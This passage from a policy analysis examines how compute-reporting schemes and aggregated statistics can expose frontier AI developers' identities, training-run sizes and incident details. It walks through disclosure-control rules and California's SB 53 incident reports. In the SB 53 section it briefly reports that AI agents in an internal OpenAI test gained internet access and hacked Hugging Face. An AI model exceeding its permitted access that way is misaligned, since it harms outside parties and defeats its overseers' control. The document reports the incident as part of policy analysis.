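Four of the five were identified, but this isn't a success rate, because people mostly remember the solved cases that made headlines. Unsolved ones are usually forgotten when the next quarterly report comes out. The same suppliers have other unnamed partners that attracted much less attention. SpaceX's second large customer is probably, but not certainly, the US government. When Tan named Anthropic, he also mentioned a fifth custom-chip customer with a $1 billion order but didn't name it (TrendForce's *Anthropic Emerges as Broadcom’s Mega-Client; Margin Challenges Ahead* (2025)). The issuer of the lessor's warrant is also unnamed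 in the filings.

Measuring the success rate would require a list of customers made in advance. A researcher could list every unnamed customer above 10 percent of revenue in a year of cloud and chip companies' filings, record the best public guess a week later, and check how many guesses turned out to be right. Nobody seems to have done this for AI suppliers. The available evidence supports only the conclusion that very large orders from frontier developers tend to become traceable within days or months. There is little evidence about ordinary customers, because hardly anyone tries to identify them.

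The customers in these cases were also identified partly through company disclosures. SpaceX had already published Anthropic's name, Broadcom's chief executive announced it, and OpenAI confirmed its deal with Oracle. Companies have more commercial reasons to talk about large contracts than about training runs, especially failed ones, so the name behind a compute report might remain unconfirmed for longer. But developers' capacity deals would still become public, giving readers the outside information they need to make a good guess.

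### What a wrong guess can do

The Broadcom mistake probably did OpenAI little harm, since it was about to announce a larger deal with the same supplier, but it left investors wrongly believing for weeks that OpenAI had ordered $10 billion of hardware. A mistake in a compute report could be more serious. A leaked record might show a much larger training run than any company has announced, and the press might wrongly attribute it to a developer that had promised to inform the government before training at that scale. The developer would then be accused of breaking its promise.

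A wrongly identified firm would also have trouble clearing its name. Its most convincing defense would be to publish the size and dates of its own runs, which it wanted to keep secret. Even a reader who is 90 percent sure of a match, as with firm A in the five-firm example, will name the wrong firm one time in ten. Code names can therefore put firms that don't appear in the record at risk.

The supplier or the authority could deny a wrong guess, but this would help readers find the right firm. Suppose, using made-up percentages, that before Broadcom denied OpenAI was the customer, a reader gave OpenAI a 70 percent chance, Anthropic 10 percent, and all other companies 20 percent combined. Ruling out OpenAI raises Anthropic's probability from 10 percent to about 33 percent, because it holds 10 of the remaining 30 points.

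### Does it matter that a guess isn't proof?

Defenders of code names can reply that these identifications are speculation until someone confirms them, and the lack of confirmation does have some practical value. A cloud company that has promised a customer confidentiality can keep its promise even if everyone suspects who the customer is. A newspaper may decline to print a name it can't verify, and a regulator couldn't fine a company based only on outsiders' probability calculations. SpaceX and Anthropic have both been able to avoid confirming who Customer B is.

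The readers who worry developers most don't need proof. Acting on a guess that gains G if right and loses C if wrong is worthwhile on average when the probability of being right is greater than C / (G + C). For example, if a rival would gain $30 million by bringing a product launch forward when K-17 is the competitor it suspects, and lose $10 million when it isn't, it should act at any probability above 25 percent. In the five-firm example, a random pick has only a 20 percent chance of being right, but knowing the provider alone raised the probability for firm A to 69 percent.

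Deniability also depends on how consistently the people who know the answer stay silent. If an authority corrected wrong guesses about K-17 but refused to comment on right ones, a journalist with five candidates could ask about each and would learn the name from the first refusal. To prevent this, the authority would have to refuse to comment on every guess, including false accusations against other firms.

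## Why totals and averages reveal single firms when few contribute

An authority that doesn't trust code names can publish totals instead. In the invented example, the record of customer K-17 (Halden AI) would become part of a total of 9.1 × 10^26 FLOP used by four customers in the United States in the first half of 2026. Readers would have no provider, chip type or state to match, but they can often guess who the four customers are. The remaining danger is attribute disclosure, because readers will try to work out how much of the total each firm used.

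### Taking a total apart

Suppose the four customers used 3.5 (Halden), 2.6, 1.8 and 1.2, all in units of 10^26 FLOP. If Halden had been the only customer in that half-year, the total would be its own figure. If only Halden and the 2.6 firm had trained models, the total would be 6.1, and the 2.6 firm could subtract its own figure to get Halden's exactly. It would know that only two firms had contributed because the published line gives the number of contributors.

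An outsider can do the same subtraction if one of the two firms has announced the size of its run. Halden can't stop its rival from making an announcement that would expose the size of Halden's own run.

With four contributors, the firm whose run was 2.6 can work out only that the other three total 6.5. It could narrow this down by pooling its figures with another firm. A compute provider may not need anyone's cooperation. If a competitor of Corvane Cloud hosts the three firms other than Halden, it filed three of the four reports itself. It can subtract their sum, 5.6, from the published total of 9.1 and learn that Halden's run was 3.5, although Halden has never been its customer.

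Averages give no more protection than totals. An average of 2.275 over four customers gives the same information as a total of 9.1. A median can be worse, because with an odd number of contributors it is one firm's exact figure.

Two totals that look harmless separately can also reveal a firm when a reader subtracts one from the other. Suppose the authority publishes a second line for runs on Nvidia chips, with three customers and 7.3 × 10^26 FLOP. The difference between the two lines is one customer and 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. If only one developer in the country is known to rent Google's TPUs, the reader learns who the customer is and how large its run was.

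The same thing happens when the authority updates a running total. Suppose the figure for the year is 9.1 from four customers at the end of June and 13.3 from five at the end of September. If the first four have reported nothing new, the fifth used 4.2. If the June total is later corrected to 9.4 with the same four customers, the change also shows that one of them underreported by 0.3.

Rounding helps somewhat. If the authority rounds to the nearest 0.5, the totals for all chips and for Nvidia chips become 9.0 and 7.5, and the reader can only place the remaining customer between 1.0 and 2.0. But a competitor can still learn roughly how large the run was from that range, and coarser rounding would soon make the totals useless for following trends.

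If the authority left out only the line for the single TPU customer, a reader could work it out by subtracting the Nvidia line from the total. The authority would also have to leave out the Nvidia line or the total, which statisticians call complementary suppression. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005), a guide to US agencies' methods that an online toolkit has since replaced, explains that any row or column with a hidden figure and a published total needs at least two hidden figures. Even two may not be enough, so agencies use software to calculate the smallest and largest value that each hidden figure could have. An economic census has thousands of figures and can still be useful with some hidden, but the chip-type example has only three, so hiding two would leave the authority with one to publish.

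### The tests that statistical agencies use

Agencies' most basic test for whether a total is too revealing is a minimum number of contributors. A minimum of three is common because, with only two, each can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's. Some agencies are stricter. When the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology surveyed US practice, the National Center for Health Statistics required four for its counts and the Bureau of Justice Statistics ten.

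Requiring a minimum number of firms doesn't account for differences in their size. Three firms with figures of 98, 1 and 1 meet a minimum of three, yet anyone who sees the total of 100 knows the largest firm's figure almost exactly. The requirement also protects better against someone looking for any easy target than against someone who wants to learn about a particular firm. Most readers of a compute total would be the second kind, since they already know which five or ten firms interest them.

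Under a dominance rule, which addresses differences in firm size, an agency withholds a total if the largest n firms account for k percent or more of it. The Economic Research Service of the Department of Agriculture, for example, used n = 1 and k = 60, so it withheld a total if one firm accounted for 60 percent or more of it.

The p-percent rule asks more directly how closely a competitor could estimate the largest firm's figure. Let T be the total, x₁ the largest contribution and x₂ the next largest. The agency withholds the total if

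T − x₁ − x₂ < (p / 100) × x₁

The left side is the combined contribution of all the smaller firms. The agency chooses p, and no competitor should be able to estimate the largest firm's contribution to within p percent.

The reasoning starts with the second-largest firm because, of the largest firm's competitors, it has the most to subtract from the total. Subtracting its own figure leaves the largest firm's figure plus those of all the smaller firms. The rule assumes the second-largest firm knows only that each smaller firm's figure lies between zero and twice its true value. Its estimate of their sum, and therefore of the largest firm's figure, can be wrong by as much as that sum. If that possible error is less than p percent of x₁, the largest firm's figure, the estimate is too close. The Committee's guide shows that if the largest firm is safe from the second-largest, every smaller firm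 is safe too.

The rule can also allow for several firms working together, in which case the agency replaces x₂ with everything the group knows. For compute reports, the natural group is all the customers of one provider. In the example of Halden and the rival provider, subtracting the group's 5.6 and Halden's 3.5 from the total leaves nothing, so the total fails at any value of p. If the 2.6 firm were acting alone, the total would pass easily at p = 20, because the remainder would be the two smaller firms' 3.0, which is 86 percent of Halden's 3.5.

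An agency may announce which rule it uses, but the guide recommends keeping the value of p secret. Suppose the agency hides a figure of 100 and, with p = 20, hides just enough other figures to leave a possible range of 80 to 120. A reader who can calculate that range and knows it extends exactly 20 percent in each direction can work out that the hidden figure is 100. A compute-reporting law that stated p would create this weakness unless the agency left a wider range than p requires.

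### A total that passes and still reveals too much

Suppose five firms contribute 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 to a total of 100. At p = 20, the total passes because the three smallest firms together contribute 35, which is 87.5 percent of the largest firm's 40 and well above the required 20 percent.

But the rule assumed that the second firm knows almost nothing about its smaller competitors. In the AI industry it knows much more, from supply contracts, permits, satellite images and chip estimates. If it can estimate each of the three smaller firms' contributions to within 20 percent, it can put their combined contribution between 28 and 42. Subtracting its own 25 from the total leaves 75, so the largest firm's contribution must be between 33 and 47. That range is within 17.5 percent of the true figure of 40, which is closer than the 20 percent the agency meant to allow.

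The second firm may have learned most of this from the total. If public estimates of the largest firm had been accurate only to within 50 percent, its figure could have been from 20 to 60. Publishing the total narrows that range from 40 points to 14. The 14-point range is cautious because it assumes that the estimates of all three smaller firms are wrong in the same direction. If 20 percent is instead the typical error for each firm and the errors are independent, the typical error for the largest firm is √(4² + 2² + 1²), or about 4.6, which is 11 percent of its figure.

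An outsider learns less because it has no figure of its own to subtract. If it knows each of the other four firms' figures to within 20 percent, it can place their sum between 48 and 72, and so the largest firm's figure between 28 and 52. That range is still narrower than 20 to 60.

Statisticians have a version of the test for informed competitors, the pq rule. It replaces the assumption that competitors know each firm only to within 100 percent with a smaller number, q. The agency withholds the total if

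(q / 100) × (T − x₁ − x₂) < (p / 100) × x₁

With p = 20, the right side is 8 for the five firms. The left side is 35 times q/100, so the agency must withhold the total if q is below about 23. The decision therefore depends on whether competitors can estimate the smaller firms' figures to within, say, 22 percent or only 25 percent, and no agency could measure competitors' knowledge that precisely. Competitors also learn more from every new prospectus, so a total that was safe when published may not be safe a year later.

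Suppose three firms report 60, 30 and 10, for a total of 100. The smallest firm's figure is only 16.7 percent of the largest firm's, so the total fails a 20 percent threshold. The second firm can subtract its own 30 from the total, which leaves 70 for the other two. Even if it knows only that the smallest firm's figure is between 0 and 20, it can work out that the largest firm's is between 50 and 70.

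An agency could add random noise to a total before publishing it, but with so few firms the noise has to be very large relative to the total. The usual mathematical standard is differential privacy, in which a parameter called epsilon limits how much one firm's data can change the probability of any published result. At epsilon 1, the limit is a factor of about 2.7. To meet this limit for a sum, the agency caps each firm's contribution, here at 40, and adds a random number from a Laplace distribution centered on zero. The scale of the noise is the cap divided by epsilon, or 40, and its standard deviation is √2 × 40, or about 57. If the true total were 100, the published figure would be wrong by more than 40 about 37 percent of the time and negative about 4 percent of the time. The same noise would hardly matter for 10,000 firms averaging 20 each, whose total would be 200,000. Raising epsilon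 to 10 would reduce the standard deviation to 5.7, but the guarantee would be very weak, because one firm's data could then change the probability of a result by a factor of about 22,000.

### What agencies do in industries with few producers

Statistical agencies usually withhold an industry's figures when it has only one or two large producers. The United States, for example, has one commercial-scale lithium operation, which extracts lithium from brine in Nevada. The US Geological Survey withheld the domestic production figure "to avoid disclosing company proprietary data" (Jaskula, 2026, *Lithium*).

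Although the number was withheld, USGS (2026) reported in its announcement of the same statistics that US lithium production had increased. Because the US has only one commercial-scale producer, this probably revealed that a single company's output had grown. A government that withheld a compute total but reported growth in some category of frontier training could make the same kind of disclosure if the category contained one firm.

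The agency can also ask the dominant firms for permission to publish. The Census Bureau, the Energy Information Administration and the National Agricultural Statistics Service did this for some surveys, according to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology. With firms at 60, 30 and 10, the largest firm's consent might be enough. That firm could subtract its own 60 from the total and place the second firm between 20 and 40, but this estimate is only within 33 percent of the true figure, too imprecise to breach a 20 percent limit. The calculation again assumes that the largest firm knows very little about the smallest. A developer that regards the size of its next run as a trade secret would also have little reason to agree.

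Counts of firms are easier to publish. According to the guide, agencies generally don't treat the number of businesses in a category as sensitive, because so much about businesses is already public. By this standard, an authority could publish that four customers trained above the threshold. But a competitor needs that number to work out other firms' figures by subtraction.

### The antitrust guideline of five firms and 25 percent

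Until 2023, US antitrust authorities had a stricter numerical standard, meant to keep competitors from using shared price or wage data to coordinate. In a policy statement on health care, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described a "safety zone" for surveys they would normally not challenge. WilmerHale's *To Share or Not to Share* (2023) lists the conditions. A third party had to manage the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five providers had to contribute to each statistic. No provider could account for more than 25 percent of a statistic, and recipients had to be unable to tell whose prices or wages they were seeing. In 2014 the FTC applied the framework to other industries.

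This is a demanding test for secrecy. If no firm exceeds 25 percent of the total, the largest two make up at most half of it, and the remaining firms together contribute at least twice as much as the largest. A competitor who knows their contributions to within 20 percent can still be wrong about the largest firm by 40 percent or more, if all its errors go in the same direction.

The total that includes Halden would fail both tests, with four customers and a largest share of 38 percent. Adding a small fifth customer would not be enough, because Halden's 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP would fall to 25 percent only if the total reached 14 × 10^26. Other customers would have to add 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP, which is more than Halden used.

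The table applies the tests to four totals. The last column adds up the largest run from each of xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. The total is about 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP, of which xAI's run accounts for 4.6 × 10^26. Because the list has gaps, the true shares may have been more even.

| Test | 40, 25, 20, 10, 5 | 60, 30, 10 | Halden's total: 3.5, 2.6, 1.8, 1.2 | Largest estimated runs, mid-2025 |
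| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least three contributors | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Largest firm below 60% | passes (40%) | fails (60%) | passes (38%) | passes (59%) |
| Competitor's possible error at least 20% of the largest firm, with little outside information | passes (87.5%) | fails (16.7%) | passes (86%) | passes (36%) |
| The same, if the competitor knows the smaller firms to within 20% | fails (17.5%) | fails (3.3%) | fails (17%) | fails (7%) |
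| At least five contributors, none above 25% | fails | fails | fails | fails |

The real developers pass the dominance rule by less than a percentage point. They pass the p-percent rule by a wider margin, but only if competitors know very little about OpenAI, Meta and Google.

Five firms of equal size would pass every test in the table, but a reader who knew they were about equal could estimate each firm's figure by dividing the total by five. Anyone who can estimate the firms' relative sizes from the chips they have can divide a published total in the same proportions. The result would be rough, because firms vary in how much of their compute they devote to training. But none of the tests was designed to protect against readers who already know the firms' shares.

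The Justice Department withdrew the guideline in February 2023. McDermott Will & Emery's *DOJ Signals Heightened Scrutiny on Information Exchanges* summarizes a speech in which Doha Mekki, then a senior antitrust official, gave several reasons. She said that algorithms had made data more than three months old more valuable to competitors, and that an exchange with five or more participants could still be harmful, especially if together they held a large share of the market. The few firms that train frontier AI models together hold a large share of theirs.

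The FTC later withdrew the guideline. According to JD Supra's *FTC joins DOJ in rescinding health care antitrust policies*, the withdrawal left it unclear how the agencies would judge exchanges of information. An authority publishing compute totals could still use the guideline's numbers as a rule of thumb, but could no longer cite them as the antitrust agencies' standard. The safety zone also did not guarantee that a survey was confidential, and surveys outside it could still be legal.

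### California's anonymized incident reports

California will probably publish the closest thing to an official aggregate about frontier developers. Its AI safety law, SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. From January 1, 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information about critical safety incidents," according to Counsel Stack's text of the law.

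These reports cover incidents rather than compute. A developer must normally notify Cal OES of a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The notice gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The small number of developers still creates the same difficulty, and the state will have to deal with it in public.

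No first report exists yet. In August 2026, California's register of agency reports listed a due date of January 1, 2027 and no filing, and nothing suggests that Cal OES has published one early. The underlying incident notices aren't public either, because developers and members of the public submit them confidentially through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the law exempts them from California's public records act.

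CalMatters (2025) pointed out that an anonymized report will not show which AI models pose a threat. Whether readers can work it out depends on what "aggregated" means in practice, and the law doesn't require a minimum number of developers per figure. If Cal OES has reviewed only one incident, a count by type or month would describe that incident alone. If it has reviewed two incidents from two developers, each developer would know which incident was its own and would probably learn something about the other.

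The state would also have to apply its minimum to the number of developers instead of the number of incidents. Five incidents would pass a minimum of three, but all five could come from the same company. A report can also reveal information about a single firm when every incident falls into one category. If the report said that all five incidents involved internal use, anyone who already knew that a certain developer had filed one would learn that it involved internal use. To prevent this in its own tables, the Social Security Administration suppresses detailed counts when they all fall into one category, according to the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology.

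In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in an internal test had gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At a legislative hearing on August 10, a Cal OES official said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The official had good reason to answer the question, but if the first report shows a single incident of unauthorized access, readers can now probably rule out this one, the best-known candidate, and look for another.

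A report of zero incidents would reveal something about every developer at once, because it would mean Cal OES had received and reviewed no reports of incidents at any of them. Incidents could still have happened, though. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

Cal OES could avoid most of these problems by reducing several incidents to one total and a few general remarks. A cautious office might do so because SB 53 forbids the report to include information that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. This would protect developers fairly well, but lawmakers would learn little from a report meant to help them decide what to do about such incidents. Cal OES and the Attorney General may also send the notices themselves to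 the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state agencies, so some officials could know far more than the public.

California may soon have more incidents to count. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) presented recommendations that include expanding incident reporting. More incidents would make a total less revealing if they came from many companies, but would help much less if they came from the same few. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists the handling of incident information among the design choices California still has to make.

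Other reports will overlap with this one. According to the law firm ZwillGen, California's Attorney General must also publish a yearly report from 2027. It will cover reports from AI companies' employees, who may describe incidents that their employers have also reported. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the RAISE Act will require New York to publish an anonymized and aggregated incident report from January 1, 2028. Suppose California counted six incidents and New York five over the same period, and a reader knew that only one developer's incident was reportable in California but not in New York. Subtracting one count from the other would identify that developer's incident in California's report. To prevent this, the two states would have to compare their tables before publishing them, as an agency does with two tables of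 its own.

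## What stays secret once the firm is known

Suppose a reader has worked out that K-17 is Halden AI. They may learn little from the name alone, since Halden's main suppliers and chip orders are probably public. The harm depends on what else is in the record, such as the size of one training run, its dates, the number of chips it used and the building that housed them. Reports that covered all of a customer's use would also show how Halden divides its compute between training and everything else. Outsiders know little about these details, even for the developers they watch most closely.

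### One run in a very large bill

The public knows roughly what Anthropic spends on compute. The total was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At SpaceX's June price, a run of 10^26 FLOP would be less than 2 percent of that bill, so even someone who knew the exact total could misjudge the size of a single run by a large factor.

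Some people estimate the size of training runs from a firm's total capacity anyway, because they have little other data. *Over eight months of progress in two* uses Anthropic's total compute to estimate that Mythos, a model the company previewed in April 2026, took around 10^27 FLOP to train. It calls the figure speculation and mentions a failed search for reliable estimates of recent models.

Benchmark scores are the other common starting point for estimating compute. Epoch AI fits a curve to the scores of models whose compute is known, then uses it to estimate the compute of other models. In its tests, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5.0. The largest error it lists was for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, which took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to train against a prediction of 4.6 × 10^24. An estimate of K-17's run that could be wrong by a factor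 of 5 in either direction would range from 0.7 × 10^26 to 17.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The method also tends to overestimate compute for newer models, because better algorithms get higher scores from the same compute. Epoch AI gave this as its reason for not calculating a figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also didn't apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because their scores depend partly on how much compute they use while answering.

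### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On December 4, 2026, two of Anthropic's co-founders gave outsiders a rare chance to check their guesses about the company's training compute. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less. He also wrote that people usually overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same points in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and explained that better algorithms have recently improved models more than bigger training runs have.

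Vladimir Nesov, who writes about training costs on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4.x models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), he considered what it would mean if the real figure were a quarter of that. He now guesses that the training run used the equivalent of about 25,000 H100 chips, not 50,000, and that the company calculates at a higher numerical precision than he had assumed.

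The disclosure gives an upper limit for an unnamed majority of models, but no figure for any single one. Nesov thinks it is consistent with larger runs for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's biggest models. The disclosure doesn't cover Claude Opus 4, because that model came out in 2025. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP with a range of 0.5 to 2 × 10^26, can't be used to test the benchmark method because it came from comparisons with other models.

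Anthropic had released an upper limit like this on training compute before. In March 2025, it told a commentator that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (note reproduced in Willison, 2025). From the cost, Epoch AI could only narrow the run to between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range.

Developers don't seem to know one another's figures either. According to IT之家, McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its peers but said the company has no access to their training data. The same article says labs usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing would have a downside for Anthropic but argued that the policy question had become more important.

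Part of the uncertainty is about what to count. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) made up 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now use much more compute in later stages, such as reinforcement learning, where a model practices tasks and training rewards good results. They also use existing models to write training data for new ones. Two developers could run identical projects and report different totals, depending on whether they counted the compute used to generate that data. backslashN relays a clarification that Anthropic's December figure includes the later stages of training.

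### What METR saw and could not publish

The nonprofit evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research from August 12 to October 29, 2026. It conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

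Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

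The title names the company, so the redactions protected only its attributes. The list suggests that Anthropic worries most about rivals learning how it improves its models. It is weaker evidence about the size of individual runs, which it doesn't mention. METR could also publish one conclusion about compute, that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, which apparently revealed less than the underlying numbers would have.

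### What rivals and investors could do with the details

A rival would probably gain most from the FLOP figure. A common approximation puts the compute for pretraining at six times the number of active parameters (those the model uses for each piece of text) times the number of tokens, which are words or parts of words. If C is the compute and r the number of training tokens per active parameter, the number of active parameters is

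N = √(C / 6r)

Nesov's old guess for Opus 4.x was 120 tokens per parameter, which at 3 × 10^26 FLOP gives about 650 billion active parameters. His new guess is 60, which at a quarter of that compute gives about 450 billion. For K-17's 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the two ratios give about 700 billion and 990 billion, respectively. These K-17 estimates overstate the model's size if the reported total includes reinforcement learning.

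Running a model takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so the model's size helps determine what each answer costs. A rival who knows Halden's prices could then estimate its profit margin and how far Halden could cut prices. Once the model is released, the rival can also compare its performance with the compute used to train it. If Halden reached the same scores with a third of the rival's compute, the rival learns that a better method exists, which may help it decide where to look even though it doesn't know what the method is.

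Dates give rivals warning of a launch, and they matter most for models that never reach the public. Kaplan's charts showed internal models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released by early December. 机器之心 reports that the November model scored 186.3 on the company's version of a combined capability index, against 179.4 for its best public model. An outsider who watched only product launches would have missed all three. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) considers the day most employees first got access to a model to be one of the most useful dates in METR's assessment.

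The split between training and other uses shows what a developer expects. A rival could see Halden shift chips from customers to a new run months before any announcement. Investors would read the same shift as a sign of lower sales now and perhaps a better product later. If a large run ended in May and had led to no product by December, they might suspect that it had failed. When a developer's shares are publicly traded, as Anthropic's have been since November, anyone who sees a record like this early could trade on it.

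### Thieves and hostile states

Someone who steals a model's finished parameters gets the model without paying for its training. The dates of a run show when a new set of parameters is likely to exist, and the provider and site show whose systems hold them. A street address may be of little use to a thief who breaks in over the internet, but it would matter more to someone trying to bribe staff or damage equipment. Satellite images already show large sites, but they don't show which building is in the last weeks of a frontier run.

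A hostile government might want chip numbers to judge how far ahead a competitor is, though it can already get a fair idea from public estimates of total capacity. The size of a successful run is harder to learn, and knowing it would let the government work out how large its own secret project would have to be. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 14,300 B200s for 90 days, less than a third of the 50,000 behind K-17. A state that had assumed it needed ten times as much compute might find that it already has enough chips.

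backslashN drew a similar conclusion from Anthropic's disclosure and called it bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. Another commenter thought it would make covert projects easier than supporters of such agreements had assumed. Nesov was less convinced, because the most dangerous capabilities may still take more compute than this. A FLOP figure also doesn't contain the algorithms that made the run efficient. If Kaplan is right that algorithms now matter most, the figure is useful for planning a copy of the project but nowhere near enough to carry one out.

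### Developers now publish some of this themselves

Critics of secrecy can point out that the companies have begun to release such data voluntarily. OpenAI published its pretraining losses on November 22, 2026, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's. Until then, according to 机器之心, labs had treated these loss curves as some of their most sensitive data. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Anthropic's fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for the November internal model.

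In September, Anthropic had also published how it divides its compute. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that about 6 percent of the compute used for AI research and development went to safety research in the week of July 13 to 20. Anthropic called the figure conservative because it left out work that improves both safety and capabilities. On November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

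These releases weaken the claim that disclosing any detail about training would badly hurt a developer. They also show how much a company can publish without revealing the size of its training runs. A share of 6 percent doesn't reveal the total, and one week may not be typical. Converting loss into FLOP requires knowledge of the algorithms, and the two companies' values aren't comparable because OpenAI measured its loss on its own code. Loss can also fail to reflect later training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores on the capability index rose from 130 to 140.5.

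The main public advantage of a mandatory report is that the developer would no longer choose what to measure and when to report it. Outsiders would find it hard to check Amodei's promise of a six-week delay without the start date of the run. Anthropic has called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and a possible means of slowing it down (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Verification requires someone outside the company to see the figures, but the figures need not be public.

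### Confidentiality law and fewer fields

The 2024 US proposal for developers relied on confidentiality law rather than on hiding names. In the Federal Register notice, the government promised to treat everything companies submitted as confidential under section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act. That section bars the government from publishing such information unless the president finds that withholding it would harm national defense. Anyone who willfully breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison.

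The law protects a developer even when its name is on every page, which a code name can't do. But the $10,000 fine is far less than a rival or a trader could make from the figures, so the prison term and the loss of a career are the main deterrents. Neither would stop a foreign intelligence service that broke into the agency's computers. The law also allows officials to use what they read, and the president's exception leaves the final decision on disclosure with the government.

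An agency can't lose data it never received. To find out whether a run exceeded 10^26 FLOP, it needs only a yes or no. To check a promised pause, it needs to know when a run started but not in which building. The agency could leave the remaining details with the provider or developer and ask for them during an investigation. It would then have less data for spotting problems it hadn't anticipated, and the provider could become the easier target for thieves.

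### Ranges, delay and restricted access

Reporting ranges does little to hide a frontier developer's name, but it can hide the developer's figures well. Suppose the outsider's estimate for K-17 runs from 0.7 to 17.5 × 10^26 FLOP, with every value in between equally likely on a logarithmic scale. The table shows how much information different versions of the FLOP field would add to that estimate. Each bit halves the remaining range on that scale.

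| What the reader sees | Remaining range (10^26 FLOP) | Information gained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No figure | 0.7 to 17.5 | 0 bits |
| "Between 10^26 and 10^27" | 1 to 10 | 0.5 bits |
| A provider's estimate, accurate to a factor of 2 | 1.75 to 7 | 1.2 bits |
| "Between 2.5 and 5 × 10^26" | 2.5 to 5 | 2.2 bits |
| The developer's own figure, accurate to 10 percent | 3.2 to 3.9 | 4.1 bits |

Identifying one of five equally likely firms takes 2.3 bits of information. By this measure, the developer's exact figure reveals more than its name did, while the widest range reveals very little. Ranges protect against theft only if the developer reports in ranges, because if the agency keeps exact figures and publishes rounded ones, a thief gets the exact figures.

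A range can also mislead when the true value lies near its edge. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called a higher value plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. "Below two" was accurate as a central estimate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

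If the authority delays publication, it can set a different delay for each field. The end date of a run loses most of its commercial value once the model is on sale. The size of the run stays useful to rivals for longer, until they have caught up with the methods behind it. Even so, models improve a lot in a year at the current pace. Anthropic's capability index rose from 169.9 for Fable 5, released in June 2026, to 186.3 for the internal model five months later. The site's location stays sensitive longest, since developers can use the same buildings for many runs, and an old address could still help someone planning an attack. However, delay prevents the public from responding to a run while it is under way.

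Under restricted access, a few outsiders see the exact figures and publish only conclusions. METR had already used this arrangement more widely. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a study of catastrophic risks. Anthropic also let METR read the private version of its risk report for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it also plans to embed evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff.

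The arrangement protects the figures well, but readers have to trust the evaluator, and the evaluator depends on the company. Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, so the 6 percent figure went unchecked. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one member of its team, who declined. A public agency with legal powers could insist on seeing the data, but its staff can also move to the companies they have studied and would still remember the figures.

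### The EU's public list

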